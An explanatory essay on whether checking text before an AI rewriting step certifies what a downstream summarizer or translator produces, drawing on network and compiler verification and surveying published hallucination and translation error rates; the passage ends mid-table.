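# Does checking a model's inputs certify what a downstream rewriter produces?

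## What a check on the input establishes

Many AI systems verify a piece of text at one step and rewrite it at the next. A research team might use a language model to draft a briefing from fifty reports, then check each statement in the draft against those reports. A second model then shortens the draft, translates it or merges it with other drafts. Readers see only the final version, so the check's value to them depends on how the second model changed the text.

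In such a pipeline, the *source* is the original material that counts as the authority on what is true, here the fifty reports. The *input check* is the verification done before rewriting, and the text that passes it is the *checked input*. A *rewriter* is any model step that produces new wording from text by summarising, translating, paraphrasing, editing or merging, and the *output* is the text it produces.

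*AFCS* (2026), a method for producing training text for language models, extracts facts from documents, compares each fact with its source passage, and drops those that the passage does not seem to support. A generator then turns the remaining facts into summaries, paraphrases, continuations and question-and-answer pairs. The stated purpose of the check is only to reduce the number of unsupported facts before the generator multiplies them.

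### Terms

A *claim* is a single self-contained statement that someone can judge supported or not. "The trial enrolled 412 adults" is a claim, but "It went well" only becomes one when someone specifies what "it" was. A claim can have several parts, and each part needs support. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of a move into healthcare. If one document mentions the first purchase, another the second, and a third the healthcare strategy, the three together support the whole claim, though none does alone.

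Here, a text supports a statement if it *entails* it, meaning that a careful reader of the text would accept that the statement follows. For example, a report that a trial admitted only adults entails that the trial admitted no children. Metropolitansky and Larson count only what such a reader would naturally infer without assumptions or outside knowledge, so a weak hint is not enough.

A claim in the output is *faithful* if the text the rewriter received supports it, and *factual* if it is true of the world. If the report misprints the enrolment of 412 as 421, a summary with "421 adults" is faithful but not factual. If the rewriter silently corrects the figure to 412, the claim is factual but unfaithful.

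*Hallucination* is output content that the given text does not support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give an example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, where several models summarised a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article did not mention the year of the election. One summary correctly placed it in 2016 but attributed the candidacy to a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Both details are hallucinations, though only the name is false. Maynez and colleagues are willing to accept true hallucinations where they make a summary better. But an input check covers neither detail, because neither was in the text when the check took place.

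An *omission* is something in the given text that the reader needs but the output leaves out. For example, a summary might report a drug's benefit but leave out its one serious side effect.

### The preservation condition

Call the checked input x, the rewriter T and the output T(x). Suppose the check shows that x has some property P. To conclude that T(x) has P as well, one needs a second premise, that T preserves P:

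P(x) ⇒ P(T(x))

Without that premise, the check on x does not guarantee that the output has the property, though with a good rewriter it often does.

Whether a property checked in the input still holds in the output depends on both the property and the rewriter. If a text is shorter than 1,000 words, a program that only deletes sentences will keep it under that limit, but it may delete some of the source's warnings. The source will usually still support each remaining sentence, although a sentence such as "He served as its CEO" changes meaning if the deletion leaves a different man and company in the sentence before it. Metropolitansky and Larson distinguish steps that output only unmodified stretches of their input from generative steps, which may alter the input or add to it. A designer can often work out in advance which properties will survive copying, but most language model steps are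 generative.

If every claim in x is true and x entails every claim in T(x), then every claim in T(x) is true. Checking that the claims in x are true establishes only the first premise. The inference is exact only for strict logical entailment. When a careful reader judges that one claim follows from another, a little doubt remains, and it can add up over several rewrites. Entailment also doesn't require completeness, so a rewriter that returned a blank page would satisfy it.

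How little it takes to break the condition shows in a single sentence. Suppose the input check has confirmed this one:

> The drug may lower the risk of stroke by 15%, but researchers have not tested it in children.

Here are three fluent rewrites.

- "The drug may lower the risk of stroke to 15%, but researchers have yet to test it in children." The figure survives and its meaning does not: a reduction of 15% has become a remaining risk of 15%.
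- "The drug lowers the risk of stroke by 15%, although researchers have yet to test it in children." Without the "may", a possibility has become a finding.
- "The drug may lower the risk of stroke by 15%, but it does not work in children." The "not" now applies to the drug instead of the testing, so an open question has become a negative result.

Each of the three versions keeps most of the original words and reads as smoothly as the original. A reader who has only the output cannot spot the change, and the approval given to the original sentence applies to none of them.

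### Supported sentences, misleading text

A fourth rewrite might stop after "15%". Everything left in it would be supported, but a parent could still draw the wrong conclusion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of how facts disappear when several models discuss a news story, tests for this problem. An evaluator compares all the facts of an article with the subset that survived and judges whether the subset would give readers a significantly wrong understanding of the event. Losing caveats, constraints, counterevidence or conditions can make the remainder misleading even when a fair amount of the content is still there.

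The order of events can also mislead, even when nothing is omitted. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, illustrate this with a story about Amy, Mike and John. In the true version, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence. To build a test, they had a model break summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events by a controlled amount, and had the model write each shuffled list as a continuous story. The test has 1,303 cases, each with an accurate summary and several misleading ones.

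They then tested whether automatic evaluators would score the accurate summaries higher, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. FactScore, which splits a text into small facts and verifies each separately, scored 50.5. The best result, 64.2, came from a model that compared the whole summary with the whole source. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may well do better at this whole-text comparison. A stronger model would not fix the claim-by-claim method, because checking claims one at a time loses the order of events. Zheng and colleagues improved on earlier claim-level methods by more than 8% by adding a separate check on order.

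Single sentences can mislead too. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) retells an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The friend hasn't been to prison, but the listener now suspects that he is tempted to steal. Grice called a message that is conveyed without being stated an *implicature*.

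A rewrite can follow logically from a true statement and still mislead readers. As *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) points out, the step from "A" to "A or B" is always valid. If the minister signed an order, it is true that the minister or her deputy signed it, but most readers of that wording would assume that nobody knows which of them did.

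So approving every claim in a text is not enough to approve the text as a whole. Even a check of the whole text covers only one selection of claims in one order, and a rewriter can change both.

### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers faced a simpler form of the preservation problem decades ago. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The file can be damaged on A's disk, in the software that cuts it into packets, in either machine's memory, on the network, or when B writes it to its own disk. Checking every packet on the network catches only the damage that happens there. Their solution is for B to read the copy back from its disk and compute a checksum, a short number derived from the file's content. A compares this with the checksum of the original and restarts the transfer if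 the two differ. This comparison catches damage from any step, so the packet checks are no longer necessary for correctness.

A network at M.I.T. verified packets on each hop from one gateway computer to the next, but it didn't check data while it was inside a gateway. Programmers who knew about the checks assumed that their data was safe. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from one area of memory to another. Over time, the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings.

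In a text pipeline, the rewriter is in the gateway's position, because the checks are on one side of it and the alteration happens inside. The rewriter's output is, if anything, harder to check, since the gateway only had to copy bytes, while a rewriter is meant to change the words. A checksum therefore can't verify the output. Two texts with the same meaning can differ in every word, so comparing the output with the source takes judgement, and the judge will miss some errors.

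The argument still allows earlier checks as a way to improve performance. On a network that loses one message in a hundred, the chance that every packet of a file arrives intact shrinks exponentially with the file's length, so a long file might need many retries. Simple checks along the way make the final comparison succeed sooner. Saltzer and colleagues treat how much effort to put into them as an engineering tradeoff. An input check can be useful for the same reason. Removing a false claim once, before rewriting, takes less work than finding it again in ten summaries and four translations, which is close to the reasoning behind the check in *AFCS*.

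Saltzer and colleagues also call their argument a guideline, "not an absolute rule", because it depends on identifying the right ends. In a live telephone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a garbled word, so the network can let some damage through. Someone playing back a recorded message cannot do this, and the reader of a finished briefing usually cannot either. For that reader, the ends are the source and the finished text, so comparing the output only with the checked input would not catch any error that the input check missed.

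### Two ways to trust a compiler

Compilers resemble rewriters more closely than networks do, because their job is also to change the form of a text while keeping its meaning. A compiler translates a program from the language in which people write it into instructions for a machine. Makers of safety-critical software sometimes prove that the program as written has the properties they need. The machine runs the translated version, however, and Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, warns that a compiler bug can invalidate everything they proved. With S for the source program, C for the compiled code, Spec for the specification and ⊨ for "satisfies", the compiler has to meet this requirement:

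S ⊨ Spec ⇒ C ⊨ Spec

It is the preservation condition again, with programs in place of texts.

One approach is to prove once that the compiler always preserves a program's meaning. Leroy's CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of the programming language C, has such a proof, checked by machine. CompCert may fail to compile a program and report an error, but the proof rules out silently wrong code from its verified core. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, 76% of them for the correctness proof. CompCert translates in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves meaning, so the whole chain does too. The guarantee still depends on trusting parts that the proof doesn't cover, including the parser, the assembler, and the formal definitions of what programs in the source and target languages mean.

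The other way is to leave the compiler unproved and check every translation it makes. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed automatically comparing the compiler's input and output after each run. An analyser produces either a proof that the output correctly implements the input, which a small and simple proof checker then confirms, or a scenario in which the two behave differently. The check doesn't depend on how the compiler arrived at its output. This is a practical advantage because any change to a proved compiler means redoing the proof, which discourages people from improving it.

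Leroy shows that the second method can be as strong as the first. A system that releases only translations accepted by a validator that has been proved correct has the same guarantee as a proved compiler. CompCert does this in one of its own passes, which assigns a program's values to the processor's few fast storage slots. A good assignment is hard to find but easy to check, so unproved code finds it and proved code checks it. No procedure can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so a safe validator must reject any translation it cannot verify, including some correct ones.

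### Why a language model has no CompCert

Both methods depend on a precise definition of meaning. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a European group of software conferences, that defining a realistic semantics for C was a first challenge. No comparable definition exists for English. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains that descriptions in ordinary language may be ambiguous, vague or incomplete. For example, "Every student read a book" leaves open whether they all read the same one. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, cite audits of collections that pair English sentences with logical formulas, in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading. To prove that a rewriter always preserves meaning, a theorem would first have to specify which reading of each sentence the rewriter must preserve.

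The rewriter is the other obstacle. People wrote each of CompCert's passes for a stated purpose and with a proof in mind. A language model's behaviour comes from a very large set of learned numbers, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes the resulting opacity as a fundamental challenge for certification. Researchers can prove some things about neural networks, for example that no swap of listed synonyms will change a classifier's verdict. But proving that a label stays the same falls far short of proving that a rewritten paragraph keeps the original's content. In *SoK* (2026), Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues reviewed 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking, and they judge it currently impractical to verify a whole pipeline in advance if it contains a large language model. They also found no framework that combines guarantees about separate components into a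 guarantee about the whole pipeline, as CompCert's chain of proofs does.

Other methods check each output against its input and are partial counterparts to translation validation. The closest one for English is FOL-Proof, which checks translations into logical formulas. A hand-built grammar of English produces the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If the grammar cannot handle the sentence or the search runs out of time, the program abstains. It accepted every correct translation on three of four test sets, and on the fourth it accepted 77.8% and abstained on the rest. When Clark and Katz allowed a reasoning program to use only approved formulas, it gave no wrong answers on three sets of logic puzzles, but it could answer only 25.5% to 70.2% of the questions, depending on the set.

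Even this checker accepted some formulas that most people would call wrong. For a few sentences of the form "Some A is not P", it approved "No A is P", a reading the grammar permits but speakers rarely intend. Kekatos and colleagues warn more generally that a solver's guarantee covers only the formula it received, so a mistranslated sentence can lead to a wrong result that is still certified.

Checking the output is easier if the input is a structured record, whose content leaves little to interpretation. *Simulate, record, verify* (2026) describes a question-answering collection for which a model rewrote such records as natural prose and a program compared every result with its record. In English, 87.2% passed on the first attempt. The pipeline regenerated failures up to twice, then used the plain template sentence for those that still failed, about 8% of items. A final audit of the whole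 collection found no violations. Few briefings start from records like these. For ordinary prose, a person or a model has to judge whether the input entails the output, and will miss some errors.

### A brief of 40 claims

Small error rates add up over a document. Take a checked input that consists of 40 claims, all of them correct, and a rewriter that spoils 2% of the claims it handles, so that what comes out no longer has the source's support. The 2% is an illustrative figure. On average 0.8 claims per brief go wrong. If errors strike independently, each claim has a 0.98 chance of surviving, and the chance that all 40 survive is

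0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

About 45% of the briefs come out clean, 36% contain exactly one spoiled claim, and 19% contain two or more. With the same rewriter, a brief of 10 claims comes out clean 82% of the time and a brief of 100 claims only 13%. For 95% of the 40-claim briefs to be clean, the rewriter could spoil no more than about one claim in 780. A stricter input check would not change these figures, because all 40 claims were correct when the rewriter received them.

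The share of clean briefs depends on whether errors are independent, which is an assumption. With the same 2% average, the share could be as low as 20%, if no brief had more than one spoiled claim, or as high as 98%, if all the errors fell in a few briefs and spoiled every claim in them.

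## Estimating what a summariser changes

The 2% error rate in the 40-claim brief was only an illustration. Published error rates for summarising range from below 1% to above 30%, sometimes for the same model. Much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure errors, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error, which documents were summarised, and who counted the errors.

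### What goes wrong

The examples below use an invented report on a waterworks. Every statement in the middle column is true.

| Error | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number | The plant had 14 leaks in 2025, up from 9 in 2024. | The plant had 14 more leaks in 2025 than in 2024. |
| Altered name | Dana Ortiz ran the plant's repairs. | Diana Ortega ran the plant's repairs. |
| Wrong relation | In January the plant replaced its chief engineer, Dana Ortiz. | In January Dana Ortiz replaced the plant's chief engineer. |
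| Invented cause | The plant replaced its chief engineer in January. Leaks rose that year. | Leaks rose because the plant replaced its chief engineer. |
| Dropped qualifier | Corrosion may explain some of the leaks. | Corrosion explains the leaks. |
| Dropped condition | Close the northern line if its pressure falls below 30 bar. | Close the northern line. |
| Widened scope | Inspectors examined six of the 40 pipelines and found corrosion in four. | Most of the plant's pipelines are corroded. |
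| Omission | Inspectors found no lead in the water. They found nitrate above the legal limit. | Inspectors found no lead in the water. |

Matching the summary's words against the source would catch the wrong name but few other errors. It would miss the misused number 14 and the sentence that says Ortiz holds the job she has just lost, because the number and every word of that sentence appear in the source.

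Shortening a text makes some of these errors especially likely. A summariser can shorten a sentence by dropping "may", an "if" clause or "six of the 40", and the sentence will still be grammatical. It can also invent a cause when it joins two sentences into one. Even "Leaks rose after the plant replaced its chief engineer" implies that the replacement was to blame.

Omissions are harder to count because every summary leaves things out. Leaving out the nitrate result could be an error or a sensible cut, depending on who will read the summary.

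Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, give a real case of a wrong relation. In a chat, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons from a shop in the city centre, and he tells her to text him the address. In one model's summary, Robert helps "by providing the address of the store". The people, the shop and the address are right, but Robert is the one who needs the address. The researchers had trained a second model to avoid unfaithful wording. In its summary, Pam provides the address, which she never does in the chat, and asks for help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning, which she had planned to do herself.

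### Apple's news alerts

In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that condensed a stack of iPhone notifications, including news alerts, into a line or two. In December the BBC complained that a summary of its alerts had contained the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was in custody accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. A summary of New York Times alerts had already wrongly reported Benjamin Netanyahu's arrest, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for him. In January 2025 a summary of BBC alerts called Luke Littler the world darts champion after he had won his semi-final but before he had played the final. Another summary attached Rafael Nadal's name to a story about a different tennis player who had come out as gay.

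Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly. In mid-January it switched them off for news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of its next software update.

Journalists had written and edited the original alerts, which is a stronger input check than most pipelines have. But the reader's phone rewrote them after the publisher could last check them, and showed the result under the publisher's name. Alerts are also already among the shortest forms of news, so a summariser has little to cut except words the meaning depends on, such as "warrant" and "semi-final".

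The known cases don't give an error rate. A handful of screenshots from millions of phones would be compatible with a very low rate. But if phones produced ten million such summaries a day and only one in 100,000 was false, there would be 100 false headlines a day.

The model's small size may have contributed. Apple had built it to run on its devices, with roughly three billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), which was small for the time. Huang and colleagues had four small models summarise news articles and chats, and used the larger model GPT-4o to mark unfaithful passages. A Llama model with one billion parameters produced unfaithful summaries in 64% to 83% of cases, depending on the collection of texts, compared with 17% to 30% for one with eight billion.

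### Published rates for larger models

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has ranked models by how often they hallucinate in summaries since 2023. It rebuilt the test in late 2025 because the leading models' scores had become close together. The new test uses more than 7,700 unpublished articles from ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Some run to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. About half are complex texts, such as a page from an electronic device's reference manual. The prompt tells each model to use only the given passage, infer nothing, and stay within 20% of the original length.

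A detector called HHEM, which Vectara also sells, scores each summary as a whole from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Models may decline to summarise an article, so Vectara also reports how often each one answers. Its main chart left out models that answered less than 95% of the time.

At the launch, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest model, had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with length. Stronger models have since replaced most of these and may well do better. But the stronger models of 2025 didn't always have low rates, so a newer model's rate should be measured.

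Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe FaithJudge, a different test that several of them developed at Vectara to address weaknesses in detectors such as HHEM. A language model judges a new summary after seeing other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations, so the test works only for articles that people have already annotated. The ranking uses 511 tasks: 72 hard articles to summarise, 150 more ordinary ones, 139 questions to answer from given passages, and 150 business descriptions to write from structured records. Among the models in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), hallucination rates ranged from 6.26% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85%.

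Google's FACTS Grounding test gives a model a document and a request, which may be for a summary, an answer or a rewrite. Other models then judge whether the document supports the whole response. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores from the test's newer version: 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Around 30% of the responses from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro therefore failed, though some may have failed because they didn't properly do what the user asked.

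### Why one model has several rates

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, has results on enough different material to show how far a rate can move.

| Task | Scorer | Outputs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the articles in Vectara's old collection | HHEM | 0.7% |
| Answer questions from given passages | FaithJudge | 0.7% |
| Summarise ordinary articles | FaithJudge | 6.7% |
| Describe a business from a structured record | FaithJudge | 13.3% |
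| Summarise hard articles | FaithJudge | 29.2% |

The 0.7% comes from Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* in August 2025, before the rebuild, when the best models had rates of about 1% or less. According to Tamber and colleagues, half of the old articles had no more than about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 or fewer. A 42-word passage gives a summariser little to confuse. Yet the hard articles in the last row came from the same collection, and researchers had picked them because detectors disagreed most often about their summaries. Even the difficult part of an easy test can therefore have a failure rate of 29% when errors are checked for in another way. With only 72 articles, that figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

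The measured failure rate depends on the judge, even when the outputs stay the same. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge Gemini 2.0 Flash's 511 outputs. OpenAI's o3-mini found 52 that failed, Llama 4 Maverick found 71, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judging its own work, found 31, so the rate ranged from 6% to 14%. Gemini also found the fewest failures in the other two models' outputs, so bias towards its own work doesn't fully explain its low count.

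Judges must also decide what counts as a hallucination. The annotators of the hard articles had a separate label for benign hallucinations, meaning background that is true but absent from the article, like the correct election year in the Goldsmith summary. The models rank differently depending on which kind of hallucination is counted. If a pipeline's output must stay within its checked input, the benign ones should count too.

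The largest difference may come from arithmetic. All three tests fail a whole output for any hallucination that the scorer recognises, so longer outputs have more chances to fail. As with the 40-claim brief, if a model spoils each claim independently with probability p, the chance r that an output of n claims fails is

r = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1.5%, an output of 10 claims fails 14% of the time, and one of 25 claims fails 31% of the time. These figures are close to Gemini 3 Pro's failure rates on Vectara's test and FACTS Grounding, respectively. The claim counts are invented, so this shows only that the two tests could agree, even though one rate is more than twice the other.

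Running the formula backwards turns a published rate into an estimate for a particular document:

p = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/n)

Suppose, again, that Vectara's summaries contain about 10 claims each. An error rate of 3.3% per summary then means about 0.3% per claim, and 87% of 40-claim briefs would contain no errors. At 13.6% per summary, 56% of briefs would contain no errors. A designer who assumed that only 13.6% of briefs would contain an error would greatly underestimate the true share, 44%, because the briefs are four times as long as the assumed summaries.

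None of these leaderboards counts omissions. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations simply by copying parts of the article.

Published rates are therefore only a rough guide to which models deserve a trial. A good estimate requires running the pipeline on the kind of document it will handle and having people compare a random sample of the outputs with the inputs. The sample has to be large. If reviewers find no errors in 100 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about one time in 20. Supporting a claim of 1% or less with the same confidence takes about 300 summaries without an error.

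### Models that reason at length

Several models with high hallucination rates on Vectara's new test, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This seems odd at first, since the same models do better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming.

The comparison between DeepSeek's two models is more informative than most, because both come from the same base model and R1 had extra training in reasoning. Vectara found that R1 hallucinates more than V3, with rates of 14.3% and 3.9% on the old collection. Its engineers read the summaries and found that R1 tended to add background that the article lacked, much of it true. A model trained to reason will sometimes make inferences even when the prompt tells it not to.

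Other tests don't show the same pattern. On the FaithJudge poster, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which both reason before answering, have the lowest rates. A later version of R1 comes third with 9.78%, well below the rate for GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models in Chinese, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode came first. That test covered both factual errors and departures from the given context, and was not specifically about summarising.

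The scorer may explain the disagreement. A detector like HHEM has more unfamiliar wording to judge when a model restates an article freely than when it stays close to the original sentences, so some of the difference on Vectara's test could be false alarms. Summary length could also matter, for the arithmetical reason above. Comparing models from different companies can't separate these effects, because the models differ in far more than how long they reason. On this evidence, reasoning at length sometimes makes summaries less faithful, but whether a model does it is a poor basis for choosing one. If users can turn a model's reasoning off, a team can run the same documents both ways and compare.

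### Science, clinical notes and drug trials

General leaderboards say little about which errors matter in a given field. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked at one that matters a great deal in science, widened scope. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and looked for three changes:

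- A result about the people in a study becomes a result about people in general.
- A finding in the past tense moves into the present, so that "the treatment was effective" turns into "the treatment is effective".
- A description becomes a recommendation.

Most of the models wrote summaries that generalised more broadly than the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human writers. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Overgeneralisation was about twice as likely when the prompt told the models to avoid inaccuracies as when it simply asked for a summary.

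These percentages are much higher than those on the leaderboards partly because the standard is stricter. A study of 80 adults in one hospital doesn't entail a claim about patients everywhere, although some of the broader claims may be true and scientists themselves often state conclusions in the present tense. A detector that looks for made-up facts could easily miss a change of tense.

*A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (Asgari et al., 2025) measured hallucinations per sentence instead of per document. Clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences from clinical notes that a model had written from consultation transcripts. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and classed 44% of these hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

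The 1.47% rate is per sentence, so it isn't directly comparable to the 30% on FACTS Grounding. If each note has 30 sentences and errors occur independently, about 36% of notes will contain a hallucination and 18% will contain a major one.

The clinicians also checked for omissions, which the leaderboards don't measure. They judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. About 17% of these omissions were major, a much smaller share than for hallucinations. But because transcripts are longer than notes, the notes still had more major omissions than major hallucinations, roughly 286 compared with 84. A pipeline that checked only whether the transcript supports each sentence of the note would miss more than three quarters of the major errors.

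The results are averages over 18 set-ups, some of them deliberately experimental. Asgari and colleagues improved the prompts and the sequence of steps, which brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies reported for notes written by people.

Summaries of drug trials seem to go wrong more often, at least by a strict standard. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) took 200 completed trials on cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial for doctors, for patients, and for insurers and others who pay for treatment, producing 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. The prompt allowed only information in the trial's record and told the models to acknowledge missing data instead of guessing.

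One annotator scored 51 of the outputs on six qualities, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Avoiding unsupported claims had by far the lowest average, 1.55, which means that at least 45% of the outputs received a 1. Accuracy of numbers and other facts averaged 2.29, so at least a third of the outputs had some flaw there. The models did better on balanced reporting of good and bad results (2.71) and on statistical claims (2.73).

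These averages come from 51 outputs and one annotator, so they are too rough to establish which of the three models is best. Some of the unsupported claims may also be harmless. For example, a summary for patients might explain how a type of drug works, which the registry record doesn't do. Still, the result suggests that a firm instruction to stick to the source isn't enough.

Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries automatically, with a small model that estimates whether the trial record entails each sentence. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims. Williams would have missed this fault, the most common one, by relying on the automatic scores alone. Supplying the models with abstracts of related medical papers improved the average entailment score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is statistically significant, but much too small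 to solve the problem.

### When the error is small enough to accept

There is a good case that, for many purposes, summarising no longer adds enough error to worry about. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of one-sentence news summaries. By late 2025, the best model's hallucination rate on Vectara's much longer and harder articles was 3.3%, or perhaps 0.3% per claim. Some of the remaining hallucinations are true background information, and some are false alarms by the detector. People also make mistakes when they summarise, and a well-designed AI set-up for clinical notes made fewer major errors than earlier studies found in notes written by people.

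If 3% of the claims that pass an input check are false, a summariser that makes another 0.3% false leaves the final text only slightly worse, and the effort would be better spent on improving the check. This argument weakens as the check improves. If only one claim in 1,000 is false after the check, the same summariser adds three times as many errors as the check misses.

The case is strongest when the summary only helps someone decide what to read. An analyst who receives summaries of 200 reports and opens the 15 that look relevant will see the original wording before acting on it. A hallucinated detail might waste a few minutes. An omission could do more harm, because the analyst may never open the report. Even here, then, it is worth testing whether the summaries leave out what the analyst is looking for. Minutes of an informal meeting are another reasonable use, if the people who attended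 will read them and can correct them.

It is weakest for texts that people act on without seeing the source, such as patient leaflets, discharge notes and news alerts. An average rate is a poor guide to harm in these texts, because one wrong dose can matter more than a hundred misspelled names. The 3.3% figure also comes from one model on one test and excludes omissions. The studies of science papers and drug trials looked for subtler changes and found them far more often.

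The number of summaries also affects whether people can check them all. At a clinic that produces 20 notes a day, the doctor who was in the room can read each one, but a service that sends out a million summaries can't check them this way. At a hallucination rate of 3.3%, 33,000 of those summaries would contain a hallucination. Whether that is acceptable depends on what readers do after reading them.

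## Estimating what a translator changes

Unlike a summary, a translation should leave nothing out. If a checked brief contains 40 claims, its Spanish version should contain the same 40, with the same numbers, names and caveats, and almost any difference in content is an error. Translation is therefore a cleaner test than summarization of how well a model preserves what it receives. It is also riskier for readers, because most of them can't read the original, whereas someone who doubts a summary can open the report behind it.

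A few differences are unavoidable because some languages require information that the source lacks. In Russian, "I bought" has a masculine and a feminine form, so anyone translating an English product review has to choose a sex for the writer. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a test in which systems translated 1,000 Amazon reviews into Russian and Serbian. Most systems used the masculine more often. Even those with a balanced total used one form more than the other depending on the product. No input check could have approved that choice, since the English text doesn't indicate the writer's sex.

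### Grading a translation by hand

Professional evaluators often score translations with a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator reads the translation beside the source, marks each stretch of text that contains an error, and gives the error a two-level category, such as mistranslation under accuracy or grammar under fluency, and a severity, either major or minor. Each error adds penalty points to a total. In the most widely used weighting, a minor error adds 1 point and a major one adds 5. The exceptions are a minor punctuation error, which adds only 0.1, and a passage too far off to count as a translation, which adds 25.

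Take a clinic's instructions for a cough syrup, in German:

> Nehmen Sie den Saft nicht auf nüchternen Magen ein. Erwachsene nehmen zweimal täglich 2,5 ml. Lagern Sie die Flasche im Kühlschrank. Rufen Sie bei Hautausschlag sofort Dr. Weber an.

An accurate translation would be:

> Do not take the syrup on an empty stomach. Adults take 2.5 ml twice a day. Store the bottle in the refrigerator. If you develop a rash, call Dr. Weber immediately.

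Suppose a model produces this instead:

> Take the juice on an empty stomach. Adults take 25 ml twice a day. By skin rash, call Dr. Weaver immediately.

An annotator might mark six errors.

| Marked text | What went wrong | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | The "not" is missing | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| juice | *Saft* means syrup here | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
| 25 ml | The German decimal comma has vanished | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
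| (gap) | The sentence about the refrigerator is missing | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| By skin rash | Unidiomatic English | Fluency | Minor | 1 |
| Dr. Weaver | The model translated a surname | Accuracy | Major | 5 |

The total is 22 points. The translation changed all four instructions, but a patient would probably notice only "by skin rash" and perhaps "juice", the two minor errors.

The total is also a poor measure of danger. A passage with 22 small slips of style would get the same score but be safe to follow, and the tenfold overdose counts no more toward it than the error in the doctor's name. Counting the major accuracy errors, four in this case, gives a better estimate of what happens to checked claims. Someone still has to read those errors to see which ones could hurt a patient.

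### Error rates at WMT

Much of the recent data on translation errors comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Research teams enter their systems, the organisers add popular language models, and people fluent in both languages grade the results. For most languages, WMT uses Error Span Annotation, a cheaper method related to MQM. Annotators still mark errors as minor or major, but they don't categorise them, and they give each passage a score from 0 to 100.

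The table shows part of the 2025 results. The error columns give averages per passage of roughly 100 words, across all the translations that people graded, including those from weak systems and the human translation.

| From English into | Best system's score | Human translation's score | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
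| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
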